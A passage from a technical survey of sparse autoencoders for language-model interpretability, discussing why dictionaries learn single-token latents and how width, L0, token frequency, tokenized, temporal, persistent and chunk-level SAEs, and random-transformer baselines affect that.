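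The team looked for such combinations with the second SAE, the one that broke down the "Einstein" latent. They had trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of the GPT-2 dictionaries, and it used about four of its 2,304 latents to describe each direction. The components of a rugby latent included sports, references to Ireland and words that start with R. The components of the Einstein latent included words that start with a capital E. Both latents look semantic, but they also add spelling information to the reconstruction. The decomposition explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and it comes from another sparse dictionary, which could merge features in the same way.

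A narrow dictionary thus misses information, while a wide one merges features that a narrower one keeps apart. The tests on practical tasks didn't reveal an ideal width in between. When the researchers used single latents to classify text from eight datasets, for instance by sentiment or language, the effect of width on accuracy varied by dataset. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. If canonical units don't exist, a layer has no single correct share of token latents, because the share depends on the dictionary's width and sparsity.

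### Too few latents

Widening a dictionary encourages merged latents, but narrowing it mixes features in a different way. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single-latent SAE on data with two perpendicular features. The first was active on 25% of samples. The second was active on a fifth of those and on no others, just as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The latent picked up both features, though it should have represented only the first, and its cosine with the second was about a quarter as large as its cosine with the first.

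This ratio follows from the reconstruction error. The best single direction for this data contains 0.24 units of the second feature for every unit of the first, and lowers the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove the mixture, because including the second feature doesn't make the latent fire on more samples.

The team calls this hedging. Unlike in absorption, one of the features has no latent of its own, so parts of it end up in both the encoder and decoder weights of the latents for correlated features.

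To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents contained pieces of features that now had their own latents, their decoder directions should have moved along the new ones. They did, especially in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. The effect was much weaker in wider dictionaries but still present at 65,536 latents.

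Changing the width to reduce one of these problems can worsen the other. In a very narrow dictionary, information about "short" would be spread across general latents, so a count of token latents would miss it. A wider dictionary can give "short" its own latent, but that latent can then absorb the general features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores in SAEBench, but *Feature Hedging* reports that they suffer more from hedging because their inner dictionaries are so narrow.

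### Too low an L0

A dictionary can have enough latents but too few of them active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this with artificial data where the correct L0, the average number of features present, is known. One experiment used five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE, initialized at the correct solution and then trained at an L0 of 1.8, mixed a component of the first feature into the latents for the other four. This component was negative when the correlation was negative, and there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

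A larger experiment used 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for frequent features were the worst affected. The trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which here would favour the trained dictionary over the true one.

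The paper proves that a top-k SAE with the correct latents isn't even at a local minimum of the error if $k$ is too low. Suppose latent $i$ fires on some inputs that also contain feature $j$, but latent $j$ misses the cut. Let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the two features, and call this set of inputs $A$. If training tilts latent $i$ towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the expected error changes at the rate

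$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

The tilt does some harm on other inputs, but the harm grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always helps overall. The proof applies even to uncorrelated features, which did not mix in the experiment. The decoder bias, which the proof leaves out, may explain the difference. In a real SAE, the bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so that tilting a latent helps only if the features are correlated.

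*Sparse but Wrong* includes a worked example that is closely related to token latents, although the paper doesn't count such latents. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, both at strength 1, and only one latent may fire. The correct dictionary has an average squared error of 0.4. Tilting the first latent towards feature 2 in a ratio of 3 to 2 lowers this to 0.154. The proof keeps the second latent fixed on feature 2, but the SAE can reduce the error to zero by keeping the first latent on $f_1$ and pointing the second along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$.

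In this example feature 2 always implies feature 1, so the zero-error solution has the same decoder directions as full absorption. The first latent covers words other than "short" that begin with S, and the second covers everything about "short". With an L0 of 2, the correct dictionary would also have had no error. A low L0 can therefore create token latents that a higher one would not require, if the dictionary has enough latents to give one to each common combination of features. Otherwise, blurred general latents are more likely.

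Whether this affects published counts depends on how many features a real activation contains. The paper estimates the right L0 from the average overlap between decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

where $h$ is the number of latents. Latents that contain pieces of the same features overlap more, and in the artificial data $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries with 32,768 latents for layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 classification tasks, using a few latents for each, also peaked near 200. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the estimate was 200 to 250. Most public SAEs on Neuronpedia have an L0 below 100.

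If these estimates are right, many of the dictionaries in which researchers count token latents probably merge features because too few latents are active. But the estimates are uncertain. At layer 5, $c_{\text{dec}}$ stays low over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out very low L0 values than for identifying the best one. Low overlap also doesn't rule out token latents, because a dictionary with one latent per token would have very little overlap if the layer's token vectors were almost perpendicular.

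### Too high an L0

In the experiment with 50 features, an L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, although many latents remained correct. If more latents can fire than there are features present, several codes can reconstruct the same activation, and a top-k loss does not favour the true features. Still, an L0 that starts too high seems easier to correct than one that starts too low. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the right features, while one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

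Real dictionaries may not have a single right L0. In a BatchTopK dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. The paper suggests that 750 was too low for the first group and too high for the second. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK on the classification tasks at high L0.

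Raising L0 should reduce the number of token latents that exist only because slots are scarce, but it may not remove all token latents. Even with enough slots for all of a token's features, splitting an existing token latent has no benefit in a top-k SAE, and an L1 or L0 penalty still favours keeping it.

### Separating width from L0

Training two dictionaries with the same sparsity penalty doesn't guarantee that they have the same L0, since width can change how many latents fire. The main comparisons differ in how they handle this:

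| Study | Model and layers | Width | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layers not specified | 3,072 to 24,576 | Not given |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 768 to 98,304 | 35 to 44 |
| *Feature Hedging*, width test | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 128 to 65,536 | 25 for BatchTopK |
| *Feature Hedging*, L0 test | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 8,192 | About 5 to 200 |
| *Sparse but Wrong* | Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a few layers | Fixed | Varied |

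Leask's GPT-2 dictionaries all have the same penalty. Their L0 rises from 35.2 to 43.8 between widths of 768 and 6,144, then stays between 42.4 and 43.9 up to 98,304. Adding novel latents from a wider dictionary raises L0, while swapping in its reconstruction latents almost always lowers it. L0 can therefore stay stable even when what the latents represent changes a lot.

Dooms and Wilhelm probably used the same dictionaries as Leask et al., since they plot a series that Bloom, one of Leask's co-authors, released for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. If so, a falling L0 can't explain why latents in the wider dictionaries are more specific to single tokens.

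But the pressure to merge features can change with dictionary width even when L0 is constant. In the artificial data with 50 features, a dictionary with only 25 latents should represent the 25 most frequent features, of which an average of 7.6 are active at once. The right L0 is therefore 7.6 for the narrow dictionary and 11 for the full one. An L0 of 8 is about right for the narrow dictionary but well below what the full one needs, so the full one has to merge features. Some of the growth in token-specific latents at layer 8 could have the same cause. Testing this would require several values of L0 at each width.

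*Sparse but Wrong* tries several L0 values at that second width, but only on artificial data. *Feature Hedging* varies width, L0 and layer one at a time. SAEBench varies width and L0 together, but mainly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The earlier absorption study comes closest to a full comparison because its Gemma Scope dictionaries differ in width, L0 and layer, but it measured absorption, not the number of token latents. None of these studies shows how the share of token latents changes with width and L0 at several depths.

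Without that comparison, even dictionaries with the same width and L0 at every layer could give a misleading profile. An L0 of 50 may be more than enough in the first layer, where the vector holds little besides the token, but much too low at layer 12, where context adds many features. The pressure to merge features would then be stronger in deeper layers, so an excess of token latents in early layers would need another explanation. It might be how often nearly the same vector recurs during training, which depends on how common each token is.

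## Token frequency and the per-token training target

Common tokens affect a dictionary more than rare ones because the reconstruction half of the SAE objective is an average over token positions. If token $t$ fills a share $p_t$ of the positions, the average error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \sum_t p_t \;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 \,\big|\, t\big]$$

If one token fills one position in 100 and another fills one in a million, reducing the squared error by 1 on the common token lowers the average as much as reducing it by 10,000 on the rare token.

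Topics, like common tokens, can be present at many positions, so frequency alone doesn't favour token features. But the SAE encodes each position separately, so a topic latent has to fire at every position where the topic is present. Suppose a 100-token passage about finance contains a topic feature of strength 1 at every position, and the word "short" occurs once and adds a token-specific vector of length 10. Leaving out either one adds 100 to the total squared error. A token latent removes that error by firing once, but a finance latent has to fire 100 times. With an L0 penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the token latent lowers the loss by $100 - \lambda$ and the finance latent by $100 - 100\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, leaving out the topic gives a lower loss. A top-k SAE has a similar bias, because the finance latent takes up one of the $k$ slots at every position.

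### Common tokens in the training text

To measure how uneven the training text is, Dooms and Wilhelm counted n-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive tokens) in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They found that about 2,000 n-grams occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. They compare the SAE to a classifier trained on unbalanced classes, which learns the most common classes best.

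To test this, they ran GPT-2 Small on isolated tokens, as in their comparison of widths, and passed the activations through Bloom's dictionaries for layers 5, 8 and 11. The more common a token was, the lower its reconstruction error and the fewer latents it activated. The trend in reconstruction error was weaker for pairs of tokens. A dictionary with dedicated latents for common tokens would give these results. However, reconstruction error was measured as raw squared error, so its trend may partly reflect differences in vector length between common and rare tokens.

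Isolated tokens are also rare in training, because only the first token in a sequence has nothing but the beginning-of-text marker before it. At later positions the activation depends on context, so the token "short" rarely produces exactly the same vector twice. Frequency can therefore favour token latents only if a token's vectors stay similar across contexts.

Dooms and Wilhelm took about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens and compared the activation at the end of each prompt with the activation for every vocabulary item in isolation. In GPT-2 Small, the nearest match was the prompt's last token in 77% of cases at layer 5 and 35% at layer 10. If strings that differ only in case or surrounding spaces count as matches, the rate stayed above 20% at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000. A high cosine similarity alone would have been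 weaker evidence, because all the vectors at a layer might share a large component.

This test doesn't use a sparse dictionary, so it is independent evidence that token identity makes up a large part of the activation and that this part shrinks with depth. The model still encodes the token at layer 10, but in a form that resembles the isolated token less. When the team compared the prompts with vectors learned for each token from ordinary text, they identified the last token in 98% of cases at layer 5 and 88% at layer 10.

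A close approximation of an activation can also lose information that matters to the model. Dooms and Wilhelm found that the last three tokens are generally enough to approximate GPT-2's activations, but warn that the approximation doesn't preserve the model's predictions. Squared error weights each part of an activation by its size. Context that changes the next word may make up only a small part of the activation, so the SAE can leave it out with little increase in error.

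### Estimating the share that rebuild common tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the latents in medium-sized dictionaries such as Bloom's reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, which they studied most closely, 76% of the latents respond to at least one isolated token. For 39% of those latents (about 30% of the dictionary), the isolated token with the strongest effect correctly predicted what the latent fires on in longer text. For 66% (about 50% of the dictionary), at least one of the activating tokens did. The 35–45% estimate lies between these two shares, but does not come directly from either test.

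They also classified the first 21 latents of this dictionary by hand. Nine (43%) were for single tokens, including "told", "example" and "Pier". Four more were for small groups of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". The single-token share is close to the top of their range, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 63%.

An estimate of 35–45% would mean roughly 8,600 to 11,100 latents in layer 8 alone. Cho and colleagues' much stricter activation-based detector found at most two in that layer. Most of this difference must come from the definitions, because Dooms and Wilhelm count a latent that helps reconstruct a common token even if it also responds to other things.

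The remaining 24% of latents in layer 8 don't respond to any isolated token. Dooms and Wilhelm describe a minority of latents that also don't respond to any of 212,000 common n-grams of up to six tokens, and they found these latents more semantic. Some latents therefore depend on wider context, even though this dictionary was trained on one position at a time.

### A lookup table for the token part

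If token latents take up space because the dictionary has to rebuild the token part of every vector, supplying that part separately should free the space for other latents. Dooms and Wilhelm do this with a table that has one learned vector $T_t$ for every vocabulary item $t$. Their tokenized SAE is

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E(x - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D + T_t$$

The encoder still receives the whole activation. The decoder adds the table vector for the current token, and this vector doesn't count towards L0 or any sparsity penalty. The table can supply whatever the activations at a token such as "short" have in common. The latents then only have to reconstruct what the context changes, so a token latent for "short" would add little to the reconstruction.

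Training starts each table vector at half the activation that its token produces in isolation. The table also needs a higher learning rate than the rest of the SAE, because each position updates only one table vector, compared with 30 latents in a top-k SAE with $k = 30$.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active latents. On layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. Preliminary runs on Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, also showed an improvement. The table below gives the relative increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

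| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary top-k | With table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The proportional benefit falls with depth, as expected if the token determines less of the activation in later layers. But three layers are too few to establish a trend, and Dooms and Wilhelm trained these dictionaries on only 70 million tokens. They saw no decline on GPT-2.

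They also estimated how much of each isolated-token vector remained in the trained table. For GPT-2, the fraction fell from about 0.6 at layer 5 to 0.5 at layer 11, and for Pythia-1.4B, from about 0.45 in the middle layers to 0.4 in later ones. Using the sparsity argument to predict how fast token latents should decline requires evidence like this gradual fall. But the final fraction depends on where training starts, so it isn't a clean measurement of the model. In one comparison, it settled near 0.3 from one starting point and rose towards 0.5 from another.

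Part of the improvement could come from size. The SAEs on layer 8 have 12,288 latents, and the table adds 50,257 vectors, which roughly triples the number of parameters. A reader of the team's post proposed training an ordinary SAE of the same total size, and the team agreed that this would be a fair comparison. They had already run a similar one, in which a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents beat an ordinary SAE with 49,152. The two are similar in size, because the tokenized SAE has about 56,400 vectors when its table is included. But the team trained the ordinary SAE on only 130 million tokens, and at the end it was still improving slightly faster than the tokenized one.

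### Whether the remaining latents are more semantic

To test whether the table changes the kind of latents in a dictionary, Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 latents from each of five dictionaries for complexity and consistency, without knowing which dictionary each came from. Complexity runs from 1 (a single token) to 5 (deep semantic content). Consistency measures how reliably a latent fits its apparent pattern.

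| Dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's, L1 penalty | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| L1 penalty | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| L1 penalty with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Top-k | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Top-k with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Complexity rises in both comparisons, from 1.7 to 3.0 for top-k and from 1.1 to 2.9 for L1. But Bloom's L1 dictionary, which has no table, scores 1.4 points higher than the other L1 dictionary without one, and that gap is larger than the 1.3-point difference for top-k. With 20 latents per dictionary, differences of this size could come from training details or chance, and Dooms and Wilhelm call the results preliminary.

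They also report that an error kept the table in the L1 dictionary from training, so it stayed at its starting values. If they scored this dictionary, fixed vectors from isolated tokens were enough to raise complexity by 1.8 points. That would suggest that a rough estimate of the token part removes much of the incentive to learn token latents, but the experiment needs repeating with a table that trains.

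Other measurements, on a larger set of latents, agree with the scores. In the layer-8 tokenized SAEs, fewer than 5% of the latents responded strongly to any isolated token. For each latent, the team also took the text that activated it most and tested how many of the last tokens it needed to fire. Compared with ordinary SAEs, tokenized SAEs had fewer latents that needed only one token and more that needed at least three. However, 10–50% of the latents in the tokenized SAEs for layers 5 to 10 were dead, generally more than in comparable ordinary SAEs.

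These results can't show that token latents misrepresent the model, because the method is designed to remove the need for them by putting their information in the table. Each table vector behaves like a token latent with a fixed strength, so if we count the table, about 80% of the vectors in the 12,288-latent SAE belong to single tokens. Moving token information to a separate part of the dictionary is useful for anyone looking for other features, but it doesn't show that the model lacks that information.

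Latents for broader concepts also seem to rely on the current token. When Dooms and Wilhelm also removed the token directions from the encoder's input, latents tended not to fire directly. They explain this with a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which fires on "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" when the earlier context fits. The current word is part of the evidence for the concept, so token identity and meaning are hard to separate completely.

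The experiments also don't isolate the effect of frequency. The table supplies the token part for rare and common tokens alike, so its benefit could come from the size of that part, from uneven frequencies, or from both. A more direct test would keep the ordinary SAE and reweight the reconstruction loss so that every vocabulary item counts equally. If frequency is responsible, the SAE should then learn fewer latents for common tokens and more for rare ones. The total number of token latents might hardly change because, according to the sparsity argument, training favours a token latent for any vector that recurs often enough.

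### Tying latents to neighbouring tokens

Another approach is to constrain how latents behave across positions. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) starts from the observation that a passage's meaning usually changes slowly while its words change at every step. Ordinary SAE training does not use this pattern, because it shuffles the activations and treats each one as a separate example.

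A Temporal SAE sets aside 20% of its latents as a high-level group. This group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, as in a Matryoshka SAE, and the other 80% help with what remains. An extra loss term compares the high-level activations $z_t$ at one token with those at the token before. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s$ as cosine similarity, the term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

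along with a mirror-image term that starts from the earlier token. The loss falls when neighbouring tokens have similar high-level codes and rises when unrelated pieces of text do. Without the comparison to unrelated text, the group could satisfy the similarity requirement by never changing at all. A latent that fires only on "short" does badly under this loss, because the word before "short" is almost never "short".

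Bhalla and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, with an average of 20 active, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The Temporal SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a BatchTopK SAE, explaining 75% of the variance on Gemma compared with 76%. Its high-level latents varied less between neighbouring tokens than its low-level latents. On a measure of the largest jump in each latent's activation, relative to the change in the model's own activation, the high-level latents scored 0.10 on Gemma, compared with 0.15 for the low-level latents.

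The team then trained simple classifiers on the latents to predict three properties of tokens in exam questions: the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than ordinary ones on the subject and the question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The encoder processes only one position at a time, so the information about the subject must already have been in that position's activation. Ordinary SAEs received the same information but represented it less clearly.

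The amount of each kind of information that appears depends on the researcher's settings. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on Pythia-160M when the team altered the method and gave each classifier five latents.

| Change to the Temporal SAE | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level group of 50% instead of 20% | +2 | +9 | −8 |
| Compare with a random earlier token | −2 | +11 | −10 |
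| Penalise differences, without contrasting unrelated text | −7 | −10 | +1 |

The model is the same in every row. Enlarging the group that has to stay consistent makes context easier to read from a few latents and grammar harder to read. The results don't show how many latents are token latents, and the extra loss applies to only a fifth of the dictionary, so the rest can be as lexical as before.

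### Letting training set each latent's timescale

A Temporal SAE requires researchers to choose in advance how many latents should change slowly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide for each latent. Their encoder produces a sparse activation $a_j^{(t)}$ for latent $j$ at token $t$, and the latent also keeps a running state:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j^{(t)}$$

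Here $\lambda_j$ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999, not the sparsity penalty. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. If $\lambda_j$ is near 0, the latent's contribution depends almost entirely on the current token. If it is 0.9, nine tenths of the state carries over to the next token. The limit on active latents applies only to $a$, so a latent for finance can fire once and keep contributing at later positions without counting towards the limit at each one. This removes much of the disadvantage that the finance latent had in the earlier example.

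Luo and colleagues first tested whether a latent's earlier activations hold information that is useful at later tokens. In ordinary SAEs, they measured how long the model's activation stayed aligned with a latent's decoder direction after the latent had fired. The alignment faded much more slowly in natural documents than in text assembled from unrelated sentences. Adding a latent's earlier activations to the reconstruction also reduced the error slightly. For BatchTopK SAEs, activations from the previous token removed 0.89% of the error on Pythia-160M and about 0.4% on Gemma-2-2B.

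Most latents in the trained Persistent SAEs are fast. Every $\lambda_j$ starts at about 0.62, so training must have lowered most of them. On Pythia-160M, one published example from the slowest 1% of latents has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.37, so at least 99% of the dictionary must be at or below that value and keep no more than 14% of an activation after two tokens. Gemma has slower latents, but even the slowest published example, with a $\lambda_j$ of 0.92, loses half its state in about eight tokens, which is short compared with a document.

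The fast examples are mostly lexical or grammatical, such as the string "white", the phrase "all of", "In" at the start of a sentence, and "function" in JavaScript code. The slow examples concern broader subjects such as cosmology, ethnic discrimination and Banach spaces. A classifier that used only the slowest latents predicted the current subject of a text nearly as well as one that used latents selected using subject labels.

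Most latents in the Persistent SAE stayed fast, which suggests that much of each activation changes from token to token, at least in these layers. If token latents existed only because an ordinary SAE can't carry information forward, far more latents should have become slow. But this is limited evidence about the model, because the Persistent SAE still has to reconstruct every position. The token part of each vector remains large and changes at every step, and fast latents are the most efficient way to supply it. The label "fast" also covers latents that aren't tied to one token, such as those for terms in quotation marks.

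The slow latents still fire at particular places. They are relatively more active on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast latents are relatively more active on nouns. The slow latents' activations vary from token to token at least as much as those of ordinary latents, and only their running state is smooth. A detector based on the tokens where a latent fires could therefore misclassify a latent whose state follows the topic of a passage.

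The comparison with ordinary SAEs isn't entirely equal, because about 22 latents fire per token in a Persistent SAE but 400 to 500 have a non-zero state and contribute to the reconstruction. Luo and colleagues report that reconstruction stays within the range of ordinary SAEs when they keep only 20 states.

They also trained Temporal SAEs for comparison and only partly reproduced the earlier result. On Gemma, the high-level latents were smoother than the low-level ones, matching the earlier scores of 0.10 and 0.15. On Pythia, the order reversed. The high-level latents scored 0.18 and the low-level ones 0.11, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17. The separation between the two groups may therefore depend on details of training.

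### Encoding a passage instead of a token

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, stop asking the dictionary to rebuild individual tokens. They divide documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, average the model's activations over each chunk, and give the SAE that average. If chunk $A$ has $L$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_L$, the input is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} x_t$$

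A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs $\mu_A$. A Cross-Chunk SAE receives $\mu_A$ but predicts $\mu_B$, the average for a neighbouring chunk of the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so neither average contains information that attention has copied from the other chunk. A Joint-Chunk SAE does both tasks.

All the dictionaries in the comparison use layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and the same billion tokens of text. Each has 65,536 latents, of which an average of 128 are active. To estimate the share of high-level latents, the team sampled 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each latent. A latent counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a semantic or functional concept and no single surface rule explained the pattern. The share of high-level latents was 17.2% for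 an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so sampling does not explain the difference.

The team also trained a Temporal SAE on the same model, making a fifth of the latents more consistent between neighbouring tokens. The judge considered 16.8% of its latents high-level, no higher a share than in the ordinary SAE. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from Mean-Chunk to averaging.

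A latent can fail the test without being a token latent, so these figures don't show how many token latents there are. A latent fails if it follows a surface rule or if the judge can't find any pattern in the passages. The judge's instructions also list named entities as surface rules, so even the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet might well fail.

Both dictionaries come from the same layer of the same model, so the rise from 17.2% to 34.8% shows that the mix of latents doesn't depend on the model alone. Neither percentage is therefore the share of Qwen's own features that are high-level.

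Mean-Chunk would have fewer token latents even if every token latent in the BatchTopK dictionary matched a real feature of the model, because averaging changes the input as well as the target. In the 100-token finance passage, averaging leaves the topic at strength 1 but shrinks the contribution of "short" from 10 to 0.1. A token latent for "short" then removes almost no error, however important that word's identity was at its own position. Words that appear in nearly every chunk, such as "the", hardly need latents either, because the decoder bias can supply most of their average contribution.

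Averaging can also create high-level latents that don't correspond to anything the model represents at a single position. At the embedding layer, no single activation contains the topic of a passage, but an average of embeddings over 100 tokens is similar to a weighted word count. A chunk-level SAE could learn a finance latent there just from words like "loan", "bank" and "shares" appearing in the same passage. At layer 21 the individual activations presumably do contain topics, but some of the rise could still come from combining words across positions.

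An ordinary SAE has about 128 active latents for each token, while a chunk-level SAE has about 128 for the whole passage. The chunk-level SAE also trains on about five million averages instead of a billion token vectors.

Comparing Cross-Chunk with Mean-Chunk avoids these problems, since both receive the same averages and only the target differs. A shared subject helps predict the next chunk, whereas a word that happens to occur in one chunk helps little. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of passages with few words in common and using one passage to search for the other. Cross-Chunk placed the right passage in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best token-level dictionary. That comparison involves averaging too, but they report that Cross-Chunk also did substantially better than the other chunk-level dictionaries,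 so predicting a neighbour seems to favour information that doesn't depend on exact wording.

In another of the paper's tests, the team rewrote passages about changing a plan to remove words, such as "wait", that had activated the latents from the two token-level dictionaries. Those latents detected under 5% of the rewritten passages, while a Mean-Chunk latent still detected 66%. The choice of which words to remove made the test harder for the token-level dictionaries. On the original passages, across five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate.

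The main experiments with these objectives use layers well past the input: layer 8 of Pythia-160M, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Activations there contain both the current token and a good deal of context, so changing the objective can change which of them the latents represent. Activations nearer the input contain less context. Persistent SAEs would be a good way to compare depths, because training sets each latent's timescale and the encoder still sees one position at a time. If slow latents were rare in early layers but common in later ones under the same training settings, it would be harder to attribute the difference to a fixed preference for single tokens.

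## Dictionaries trained on random transformers or from new seeds

Changing the dictionary's training objective changes the mix of latents, but those experiments all used trained models. Researchers have also kept the objective the same and trained dictionaries on networks with random weights. If these dictionaries also contain token latents, then finding such latents in a trained model's dictionary isn't enough to show that the model learned anything about those tokens.

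### The same dictionary on a random model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained top-k dictionaries, with $k = 32$ and 64 latents per model dimension, on the residual stream at various depths.

The experiment compared the trained model with four variants. Two have new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. One of these keeps the trained embeddings, and the other randomises them too. The third variant is the model before its first training step. The fourth is a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives each token a new random embedding every time it occurs.

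To score each dictionary, the team had a language model explain 100 latents from the text that activated them most. The language model then saw passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the latent fires on those tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the three random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random models did relatively worse at the smallest model sizes.

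The published examples suggest that random models can score well because it is easy to predict where latents that respond to a single word will fire. In Pythia-6.9B with random weights and trained embeddings, the strongest examples for one layer-12 latent are all on the word "small". Its explanation begins "Adjectives describing size", which makes what is probably a token latent sound like a concept. A layer-24 latent fires on "tasks" both in text about earning cryptocurrency and in text about mitochondria.

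### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. Let $A_i(t)$ be the total activation of latent $i$ on token $t$ in the passages used to explain it. The token entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_t \pi_i(t) \log \pi_i(t), \qquad \pi_i(t) = \frac{A_i(t)}{\sum_{t'} A_i(t')}$$

With natural logarithms, a latent that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over 20 tokens scores about 3. Each vocabulary item counts separately, so a token latent that responds equally to four spellings of "short" scores 1.39.

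| Model | Fixed embedding for each token | Trained weights after the embedding | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | Yes | Rises with depth |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | Yes | No | Generally low at every depth |
| Random weights and embeddings | Yes | No | Generally low at every depth |
| Before training | Yes | No | Generally low at every depth |
| Noise control | No | Yes | High at every depth |

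The noise control shows that the training objective can't create token latents from just any data. The data must contain a vector that recurs when the token does. The random models show that such a vector is enough, even if no part of the network has been trained, as the lookup-table argument predicts.

An abundance of token latents in early layers is roughly what any transformer would give, trained or not. The rise in entropy with depth is better evidence about the model, because it appears only in the trained model. The dictionaries have the same $k$ and the same relative width at every layer of every variant, so a fixed preference for token latents can't explain the rise by itself.

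A higher average entropy could mean either that there are fewer token latents or that the other latents are broader. Entropy is also measured only on the passages that activate a latent most strongly, so a topic latent that peaks on one word can look like a token latent. However, a plot of individual latents in Pythia-6.9B shows that the trained model's dictionaries include some with both high entropy and good explanations, which suggests that these latents follow a pattern broader than a single word. In the random models, latents that fire on more tokens generally have worse explanations.

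### What a random transformer carries forward

A transformer with random weights still carries information about its input in the residual stream. If attention contributed nothing, the vector for "short" would be the same at every occurrence, no matter how many random layers it had passed through.

Random attention adds context, but probably not much. If a random attention head spreads its weight evenly over 100 earlier tokens whose vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the average of those vectors is a tenth as long as each one. Real random heads spread their weight less evenly, but they can't single out the few earlier words that matter. The current token can therefore still determine much of the vector at every depth, which would keep token latents useful.

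Heap and colleagues make a related argument about sparse structure in general. If an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The sparse strengths $z$ stay the same when the directions change. Toy experiments suggest that a small random MLP may preserve such structure and even make it sparser. They do not establish whether preservation or amplification matters more in random transformers.

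They also point out that a dictionary may describe a random network correctly. Carrying token identity forward is a simple form of computation, and the information is present at layer 24 of a random Pythia model. A trained model's residual stream also carries token identity forward, so a token latent there can accurately describe the activations without reflecting anything the model learned to do.

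### Tests that separate trained and random models

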